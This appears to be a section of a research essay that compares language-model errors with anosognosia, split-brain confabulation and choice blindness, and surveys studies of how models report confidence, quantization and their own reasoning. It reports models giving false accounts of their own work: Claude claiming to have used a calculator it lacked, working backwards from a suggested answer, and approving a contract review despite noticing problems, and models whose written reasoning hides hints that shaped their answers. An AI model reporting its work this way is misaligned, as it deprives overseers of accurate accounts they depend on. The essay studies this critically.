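Here d′ measures how well the answers themselves separate the options, and meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 when confidence captures all the information behind the answers and near 0 when it captures almost none. One study in the survey calculated confidence from token probabilities and found ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05. Another asked models to state their confidence and found ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92. The two studies used different models and questions, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But both ranges are far above 0, the ratio we would expect if models had no signal of their own errors.

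The way researchers ask models for their confidence also matters. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of responses fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better results, so some of what looks like poor self-knowledge comes from how models report their confidence.

The evidence that confidence drives behaviour is weaker. According to Liu, Gani and colleagues, leading models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with it. Models often don't change their approach even when their activations contain information about a likely failure. In one project, a separate classifier that read a model's internal signals led to better decisions about when to use a tool, which suggests the model wasn't making full use of those signals.

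The second claim therefore fits more of the evidence, and rewards for guessing could explain why the signal has so little effect. The first claim may still hold for some errors. The survey cites work showing that hallucinations with high certainty also occur across different models and tasks. A misconception that appears on thousands of web pages may be indistinguishable from a fact inside the model.

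### Models with coarsened weights

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested the comparison directly by altering models and checking whether the models could report the change. They used quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a coarser set of values to save memory. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using three rounding methods.

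They asked each model whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. Each question came in 240 versions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The original models gave unreliable answers, and the 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit copies reported quantization more often, but others didn't, and the results varied widely with the rounding method.

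To test a remedy suggested by the video studies, the researchers gave each model one of its own answers to an earlier, unrelated question and then asked about its weights again. This produced no consistent improvement.

The change was still easy to detect in the models' activations. The researchers put the same 3,000 questions to an original model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit copies, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify which of the three models had produced the activations. Before the first rounded layer, the probe was right a third of the time, which is chance. Immediately after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. A similar probe that classified the models' written answers was right just under 40% of the time.

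### Why the trained report did not generalise

Izawa and colleagues then tried to train the missing ability, first from text and then from activations.

| What the model had to do | Chance | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind a single text | 33% | about 38% |
| Choose between two texts | 50% | about 61% |
| Choose among three texts | 33% | about 60% |
| Report its own precision, familiar rounding method | 33% | 100% |

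For the last task, the researchers added a small set of extra weights that the original model and its two copies shared. All three received identical prompts, so the right answer had to come from their activations. The models soon answered perfectly, even when the question's wording was not in the training examples.

This success didn't carry over to other kinds of rounding. When the researchers attached the same extra weights to 8-bit copies made by the other two methods, every copy answered "16-bit". Accuracy also dropped sharply when they kept the same rounding method but changed how many weights shared a scaling factor. Training on two methods together didn't solve the problem.

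Each quantization method produces its own pattern of rounding errors, which shifts the activations in a different way. The training rewarded the model for labeling a few of these patterns correctly. It didn't require the model to learn a feature that all quantized models share, and there may be no such feature. Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model to recognize its unmodified state and report any departure from it.

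The probe's near-perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe learned from labelled activations of all three versions, while a single copy has only its own activations and nothing to compare them with. Similarly for text, a trained model could pick out a 4-bit copy's answer more than 85% of the time when it had other answers for comparison, but was barely better than chance with one answer alone. So the versions' activations differ, but they may contain nothing that marks a copy's state as impaired.

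The comparison with patients has other weaknesses. Anyone who watches a video of a motionless arm can see the deficit, but the copies' written answers showed almost no sign of quantization. Most 8-bit copies scored within a point of the original on two standard benchmarks, so they had hardly any deficit to notice. A fairer test would show a badly impaired copy many of its own wrong answers alongside the correct ones. One candidate is a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B that lost 43 of its 69 points on one benchmark.

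The questions were different too. Doctors ask patients whether they can move an arm, and a patient can answer correctly without knowing which part of the brain the stroke damaged. Asking a model for the precision of its weights is more like asking a patient which part was damaged. A closer parallel would be to ask the original model and the impaired copy to predict how many benchmark questions they will get right. If the impaired copy still predicted the original's score, it would resemble a patient with one paralyzed arm who expects to use both hands to put on gloves.

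Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in a basic way. Anosognosia follows damage to a monitoring system that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed one for quantization.

### Indifference to a known fault

Babinski, who named anosognosia in 1914, also described patients who admit they are paralysed but don't seem to care. He called this anosodiaphoria. One such patient told his doctors he could "almost do it, but it just won't come", and went on chatting cheerfully.

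The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui argues in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) that this fits some failures of language models better than anosognosia does. He gave ten models long documents containing contradictions between distant sections. For example, one clause of a contract sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent some of them to a Tokyo court. When a single instance of a model read the whole document, nine of the ten models missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions. When software divided the document among five instances and merged their reviews, the same models missed between 74% and 100%.

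Most of these failures don't need a clinical explanation, because the instance that read one clause usually hadn't read the other. But in one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its private notes that several sections of the contract favoured the same party. In the final report, the model identified none of the four contradictions and approved the work. Fukui concludes that the model had detected the problem but given it no weight.

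The evidence for this is thin. A contract can favour one party throughout without contradicting itself, so the notes may not have contained the finding that the report left out. Fukui also tried to measure how often such unconcerned reports occur, but only 17% to 50% of the cases his automated judge flagged were genuine, and he gives no rate. And the fault was in the document, whereas anosodiaphoria is indifference to a fault of one's own. A better example would be a chatbot that says it can't check references and then supplies one without reservation. Even there, "indifference" would describe the behaviour without explaining it, and a reward for answering could produce the same behaviour.

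### Explanations after the answer is revealed

A model can also describe its error in detail once someone has pointed it out. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices.

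| Model | Accuracy with no background given | Mean confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Matching at random would give the right answer a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, yet it produced by far the most explanations that mentioned stereotypes. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgment.

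That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the three most accurate also mentioned stereotypes most often. The count covers any use of the word, whether or not the model applied it to its own reasoning. Lee didn't test any people on the three texts and chose them because they run against expectations, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the models would do on other writing.

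Each session was separate, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply its own explanations. Lee proposes showing a model the same three answers again, in a new order, after the reveal. But the model could copy the ages it had just received, so the second round would need new texts.

The glove task suggests how to do this. A model would estimate its accuracy, match one set of texts, learn which answers were wrong and then estimate its accuracy on a new set, all in the same conversation. If it behaved as the patients did with objects on their left, it would acknowledge the errors and then raise its estimate again. One study that Liu, Gani and colleagues cite suggests that models might behave this way. It found that models, unlike the people in the study, struggled to adjust their confidence based on their past performance.

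## Split-brain patients and made-up explanations of one's own behaviour

Lee asked models why they had matched texts to the wrong writers, but had no independent record of what caused the errors, so nobody could check the explanations. Researchers who study split-brain patients have such a record, because they control what they show to each half of the brain. In their best-known experiment, a patient confidently gave a false reason for something his hand had just done.

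### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The corpus callosum is the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it when severe epilepsy resists other treatment, and in some patients they cut smaller connections as well. Afterwards the patients hold normal conversations, many have jobs, and they say they feel no different. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this lack of visible effects led the brain researcher Roger Sperry to investigate what the corpus callosum does, starting with cats and monkeys.

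The effects appear only in special tests. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually produces speech. If a researcher briefly shows a picture to the left of where the patient is looking, it goes to the right hemisphere, and the patient usually can't name it. Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, describe what happened when a researcher showed each hemisphere a different picture:

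1. The left hemisphere received a chicken claw and the right hemisphere a snow scene.
2. The patient pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.
3. The experimenter asked why he had chosen each card.
4. He replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The left hemisphere had the information to explain why the patient had picked the chicken, but not why he had picked the shovel. He could have said that he didn't know. Instead, he gave a reason for the shovel that fitted the claw.

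Other patients gave similar answers. When researchers sent one patient's right hemisphere an instruction to stand up, he stood and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Another saw "smile" with his right hemisphere and "face" with his left, and drew a smiling face. Asked why, he said, "Who wants a sad face around?"

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter", a process in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations even when it lacks the relevant information. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) argue in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* that the interpreter probably works in everyone and helps people feel unified and in control of their actions. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* builds a theory of self-consciousness on the interpreter.

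Some of the evidence comes from tests of reasoning and memory. Researchers showed patients pairs of objects, such as a match and a log, and asked them to point to the result of combining the two. The patients could pick the bonfire only when the objects were shown to the left hemisphere, although both hemispheres had a large vocabulary. In a memory test, patients using the left hemisphere wrongly recognized new scenes that fitted the theme of the ones they had seen, but they remembered the scenes accurately when using the right hemisphere.

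Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right hemisphere rejects those that conflict with the evidence. They cite a study of 64 patients with anosognosia, in which only those with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability at a task they had just failed. They also describe a woman who believed her left arm belonged to her mother. Researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which temporarily increases activity in the right hemisphere. For up to two hours afterward, she recognized the arm as her own.

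This division of labour resembles Hirstein's two-stage account of confabulation, but the evidence for the division is mixed. Some studies found that damage to either hemisphere can make people persist with a rule that no longer works. Marinsek and colleagues also warn that these tendencies come from particular regions and may not apply to a whole hemisphere.

### How divided is a split brain?

On the classic view, split-brain surgery leaves a patient with two minds, only one of which can speak. In one experiment, researchers questioned a patient's right hemisphere, and he spelled his answers with Scrabble tiles. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled "automobile race", although he usually said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. Marinsek and Gazzaniga take such results as evidence of two independent streams of consciousness.

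*Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, describes a less complete division. Patients can detect and locate a flash of light anywhere in the visual field, whether they answer aloud or with either hand. When patients in earlier studies said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that one patient's automatic processing was split between the hemispheres but that his deliberate processing seemed unified.

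Information may still travel between the hemispheres through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact. Patients may also use cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere starts a tiny movement of the eyes or face that gives the other a clue. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* notes that this kind of sharing develops in the years after surgery. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

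The patient's explanation of the shovel was false in either case. But if some information about the snow scene could reach the part of his brain that produces speech, we can be less sure that he had no access to the real reason.

We also don't know how often patients invent reasons. The famous examples are single exchanges with members of a small group of patients, so they can't show how often someone would say "I don't know". Patients don't always claim the left hand's actions as their own, either. One woman found herself opening a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left, and blamed poor coordination in the muscles of her left side.

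### Invented reasons in healthy people

People with intact brains also give false reasons for what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements, so they explain those judgements using general beliefs about how decisions work. Bortolotti gives the example of an imaginary shopper, Roberto, who chose the rightmost stockings without knowing that their position had influenced him.

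Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that the evidence compared individuals' explanations with effects measured across groups. If most shoppers choose the rightmost pair, position must have influenced some of them, but any one shopper may have chosen for exactly the reason she gave.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem by recording each person's decision. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly swapped the pictures before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and explanations of real choices, so a fluent answer isn't evidence that the reason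 is true.

These experiments don't show that people invent all their reasons. In 2021 Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to study choice blindness and found that people's reports combined internal evidence about the decision with what the researchers told them. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

The type of report also matters. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one is attending to from explaining why one did something, which often requires further inference. A review of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking changed performance.

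### What the analogy claims about models

If the split-brain analogy holds for a language model's explanations of its own behaviour, one computation produces an answer and a later one constructs a plausible reason for it without using the real cause.

The split-brain analogy doesn't explain why chatbots make errors about the world, such as false dates and invented birthdays or citations. Suppose a chatbot wrongly dates Kalai's dissertation to 2002. When the user asks where the date came from, the chatbot says that it checked a library catalogue, although it has no search tool. Both answers are hallucinations, but only the second resembles the patient's explanation about the chicken shed.

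To support the analogy with split-brain patients, researchers have to show that a model's explanation of its behaviour is false and that the computation that produced the explanation did not use the real cause of the behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns only whether the explanation is false or incomplete.

### Adding one way and explaining another

The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

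Haiku's explanation was partly right, because the model had combined the 6 and the 9. But it had used a rough estimate where the school method carries the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding. This fits easily with the statistical account, since the school method is the likely answer whatever happened inside the model.

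In another test, the researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, although their method could have missed one. When the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards from that answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8.

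### Hints that change the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many cases in which a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. In one study, researchers wrote prompts with multiple-choice example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, but never mentioned it in their explanations. In another study, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

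Barez and colleagues hold that faithful reasoning must include every critical cause of the answer, so it is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that affected the answer. But omitting a cause is different from inventing one. The patient in the claw experiment did both when he left out the snow and added a chicken shed. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still describe other considerations that affected its answer. The model also writes this reasoning before its answer, so the answer may depend on the reasoning, whereas the patient was explaining a choice he had already made.

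Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Still, many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning as an account of what happens inside it. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention the technique and classified 217 as basing a central claim on it.

### Self-reports that follow the wording

Models also describe their own states, and these descriptions can change when the situation doesn't. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. The models had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

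The models could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state", though it only returned a message that the reset was complete. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points on the next action, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool that checked the system's status changed ratings less in every model, and not at all in Opus. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even without the soothing reply. An instruction to ignore such language did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

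The models chose when to use the tool, so part of the drop could be an unusually high rating returning to normal. But ratings were also lower over the whole session than in runs with the neutral tool, which suggests the wording had a real effect.

Szeider points out that the reports might be unfaithful, or might faithfully track an internal state that the wording had changed. Similarly, a person who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less. Either way, the ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task, but this doesn't show that the models invented them.

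### Turning activations into English

Researchers can avoid asking a model to explain itself by translating its activations directly. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders use two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and the other turns the phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

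share recovered = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

For three Claude models, the share was about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows that a description identifies the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, someone could replace the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would fall only to the extent that the new wording made the reconstruction less accurate.

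Their paper reports no new experiments, but they cite results that partly support their argument. Anthropic's researchers found that removing true claims from the descriptions worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones, and that removing related false claims worsened it more than removing unrelated ones, so claims closer to the truth were more useful for reconstruction. However, the researchers tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about its reasoning.

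The descriptions do contain information that affects behaviour. In a test with rhyming couplets, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and calculated the resulting change in the reconstructed activation. Applying that change to the model made it end the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence for the state's role came from changing the model, not from the reconstruction score.

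The copy that writes the description receives the activation as its input, whereas the patient's speaking hemisphere did not receive the snow scene. The copy can still misdescribe what the activation does.

### Why behaviour alone can't show that a reason is invented

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer identifies what caused that answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions included an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed the choice to the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

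We can't tell from the transcripts whether the models invented their reasons. The computation behind an explanation might ignore the expert's opinion, or it might use the opinion without mentioning it. Both would produce the same transcript, so more transcripts can't distinguish them.

Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the moment of the answer into the computation of the explanation. This changed the model's predictions for the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. States from a prompt in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting any state at all.

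In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the models' activations that very accurately identified which option the expert had named. Altering the activations along this direction affected one model's explanations. But altering them along a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

None of the three main models passed the tests. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and scrambled directions changed its activations by different amounts, so the comparison wasn't fair. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cause is "not established", which is weaker than saying the models didn't use it.

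### The connection that isn't cut

Surgery has cut a split-brain patient's main route from the snow scene to speech. This is the main difference from the models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, which still had the sentence about the expert in context when they explained themselves and could also draw on the internal states they had computed while reading it. Lindsey's concept-insertion experiments suggest that models sometimes use such states when they judge whether they meant to write a word.

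Some causes are harder to put into words, such as the parallel pathways that Haiku used for addition, which no text in the context describes. Later computations can still access the activations those pathways produced, but the model would have to learn how to describe them. Copying people's explanations of arithmetic doesn't teach it that. Healthy people in choice experiments are therefore a better comparison than split-brain patients, because the connections in their brains are also intact.

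This difference can be tested. If a model is cut off from the causes of its answers, training it to explain them should work no better than training a different model to do so. If it has access but doesn't use it, training should teach it to explain them better than the other model can.

Li, Guo and colleagues made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A", then removed the hints to see whether its answers changed. They trained one copy of Qwen and one Llama model to predict the results. In a second task, the models had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's internal states with states from a different sentence.

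| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about removing a hint | Exactly right about replacing a state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The untrained Qwen predicted a changed answer on only 8.6% of the hint questions, but about half of the answers changed. Training greatly improved its accuracy, which counts against a strict version of the split-brain analogy. But Llama's results show that another model can learn much of this too. Its score on the hint task was about two-thirds of the way from the untrained Qwen's score to the trained Qwen's.

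The trained Qwen may not have drawn on what actually caused the original answer. It could have worked out its own answer to the question without the hint, which is easier for a copy of Qwen than for Llama. It was also a retrained copy describing the original model, so it was not strictly explaining itself.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. The Llama models' advantage over Qwen therefore seems to come from having activations similar to those they describe, not from being the same model.

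Split-brain patients can also learn to work around the missing connection, for example by cross-cueing, where one hemisphere picks up an outward sign from the other, such as a facial movement. This is more like Llama learning to predict Qwen's behaviour than like Qwen using its own states.

The statistical account fits these results without assuming that models have anything like a split brain. Models trained on people's explanations reproduce the usual ones, and training that rewards accuracy makes their explanations more accurate.

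### Correct instructions and wrong answers

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) uses the term "computational split-brain syndrome" for a different mismatch, between explaining a method and applying it. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but when asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and got the right result using the same two numbers as an example.

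This is almost the reverse of the claw experiment, in which the patient's left hand chose a suitable card but his explanation was wrong. Claude's explanation was right and its answer was wrong. The explanation also described a general method, not the reason for Claude's own answer. The addition example is closer to the patient's case, because Haiku's sum was right but its description of how it got the sum was wrong.

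Zhang attributes the problem to the architecture and training objective, and predicts that it will persist in larger models. But the analysis excludes models that reason step by step or use tools, which Zhang counts as ways around the limitation. This makes the theory hard to refute, because those models' successes can't count as evidence against it. These workarounds also set models apart from split-brain patients, who can't reconnect their hemispheres by talking through a task, although speaking aloud might give the right hemisphere useful clues.

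### A left hemisphere without a right?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, compare language models to a left hemisphere that has lost the restraining influence of the right. They point out that confabulation often accompanies right-hemisphere damage, and suggest that human oversight can substitute for the missing hemisphere. They also expect developers to connect several specialized models, much as the brain connects specialized regions.

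The work that Marinsek and colleagues review gives the comparison some support. The left hemisphere falsely remembered scenes that fitted a theme, and these false memories resemble a plausible but false dissertation title more than the shovel explanation does. However, Smith and colleagues take most of their claims about the hemispheres from a single book by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. Their account also fits poorly with Schnider's patients, who confabulated after damage to much less than a whole hemisphere.

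They present the comparison as a metaphor and don't test it. The advice to use human oversight doesn't depend on the comparison, since people check each other's work without any theory of the hemispheres. Connecting specialized models is also reasonable on ordinary engineering grounds.

The metaphor also gives a human overseer little guidance about what to check. A doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis by reading its stated reasons could miss a hint that the model followed but didn't mention. She would be more likely to find it if she removed the suspected hint and ran the case again, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen.

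## Whether the analogies require a mind that perceives or believes

A doctor can remove a hint from a case and run it again without deciding whether the model believes its diagnosis. But several philosophers reject the words "hallucination" and "confabulation" for language models because both seem to require a mind. If they are right, the comparisons of mechanism might also fail.

### The argument from experience

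The objection to "hallucination" has three steps:

1. A hallucination is a perceptual experience with no outside stimulus.
2. Language models have no experiences.
3. Therefore language models don't hallucinate.

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) treat "hallucination" as a metaphor and argue that it fails in three ways. First, the two things it compares are too different, because people have conscious perceptual experiences and there is no evidence that chatbots do. Second, in their view, one can't be mapped onto the other, because hallucinations belong to perception, whereas a chatbot's answer is language production, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action. Third, the source of the metaphor is itself unclear, because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are.

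The claim that models lack experience depends on what "conscious" means. Pantsar and Fabry count an experience as conscious if it has a felt quality, is available for further cognitive processing, or both. The text in a model's context is available for further processing in a fairly plain sense, so models come close to qualifying as conscious under this definition. The argument that models lack experience is stronger if it relies on felt quality alone.

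A functionalist would instead define a hallucination by its causal role and deny that it has to be an experience. A state is then a hallucination if an expectation produces it when the signal should have, and if it affects reports and actions as a perception would. Whisper roughly fits when it transcribes a sentence nobody spoke, because its transcript, though language production, is also an estimate of what the recording contains. The invented dissertation titles still don't fit, because the chatbots had no signal to misread.

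The argument also shows less about mechanisms than about words. Pantsar and Fabry accept that a useful mapping can leave out parts of either side. Comparing a heart to a pump is useful although no pump is alive. A language model's lack of experience would undermine the comparison only if the explanation depended on experience, and the formula that combines a prior with a signal has no term for experience.

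### The argument from belief

The objection to "confabulation" has the same form:

1. People who confabulate sincerely believe what they say.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. Therefore language models don't confabulate.

Bortolotti and Cox, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, describe the confabulated story as "genuinely believed by the subject reporting it", and belief is one of Hirstein's six conditions for confabulation. But Moscovitch found that confabulating patients tend to keep or drop a story with equal indifference, so if they do sincerely believe it, sincere belief requires fairly little commitment.

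Whether language models could have beliefs depends on what belief is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, review the main theories of belief and find that most don't require a believer to be conscious.

| Theory | What it takes to believe something | Consciousness required? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | A tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true | No |
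| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Tendencies to act, think and have conscious experiences in certain ways | Yes, except in borderline cases |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent with the belief | No |
| Representationalism | Suitable states inside the believer | Usually not |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, in which software stores a model's observations and plans as sentences and feeds them back to the model. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party written into its description. It invited every resident and asked what activities they wanted, and this behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the goal. The stored sentences are also obvious candidates for the agent's beliefs. A plain chatbot has no such store, so we have to judge from its answers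 whether it has beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could stand for a model's belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They assumed that each yes-or-no decision followed a simple rule:

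log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

Here *z* is the model's degree of belief, and *a* and *b* describe how a particular kind of decision depends on it. For example, if *z* is 60%, a model that follows its instructions should accept a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 33%. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the other responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

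Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is what belief is. For an interpretationist it nearly is, so the unqualified claim that models have no beliefs looks wrong for capable models in these fields. But Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the models evidence to reason from, unlike a question about an obscure birthday. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, it had at most a weak belief in each of many dates, whereas a confident answer expresses a strong belief in one. A misconception that a model repeats however the question is worded is a better candidate for a belief. The arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations are therefore the ones a model is least likely to believe.

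Pantsar and Fabry have two further objections. The first is that confabulating about the past requires seeming to remember it, and chatbots have no personal past. This rules out false memories in chatbots, but not the kind of confabulation in which a patient blames arthritis for a paralysed arm. The second is that people confabulate to make sense of events that matter to them. That is only one theory of confabulation, and Schnider's reality filter theory explains, without assuming this motive, why a patient leaves therapy for imaginary appointments.

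### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a chatbot literally believes anything. They describe it as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, or more exactly as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation continues. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. At the end it names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name a different one, because it never settled on an object at the start.

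On the role-play view, we can still distinguish kinds of falsehood. A chatbot trained before the 2022 World Cup final may name France as champions because it is playing an honest person with old information. If a user resamples the answer several times, it will stay much the same, whereas a chatbot that is making things up will give answers with different meanings. A chatbot playing a deceiver may be consistent within a single conversation but tell different users different things, depending on what they already know.

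By this test, the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were made up. Semantic entropy measures the same kind of variation, and both methods can be used without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training and were unsure how well their account fits post-trained models. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan accepts that saying chatbots literally believe things becomes more legitimate as they gain ways to consult the outside world.

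In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether a model's internal representation of what is true stays the same when it plays a role. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They then used a probe, trained on true and false statements, to estimate from the model's activations whether it represented claims the character would have accepted as true. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

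Prompting the model to play a character changed what it asserted but had little effect on the probe's reading. Three kinds of training had different effects:

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

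The malicious model faced different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Shanahan and colleagues call a chatbot "role-play all the way down". The small shift in the first row counts against a strong reading of that phrase, because something in the model stayed nearly fixed while the character changed. However, the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model takes it to be true. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested established falsehoods rather than claims the model had invented, so we don't know how a model represents a false dissertation title it made up.

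### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the word "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar keeps track of it in order to hide it. Hicks and his colleagues call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" if he has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that it is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

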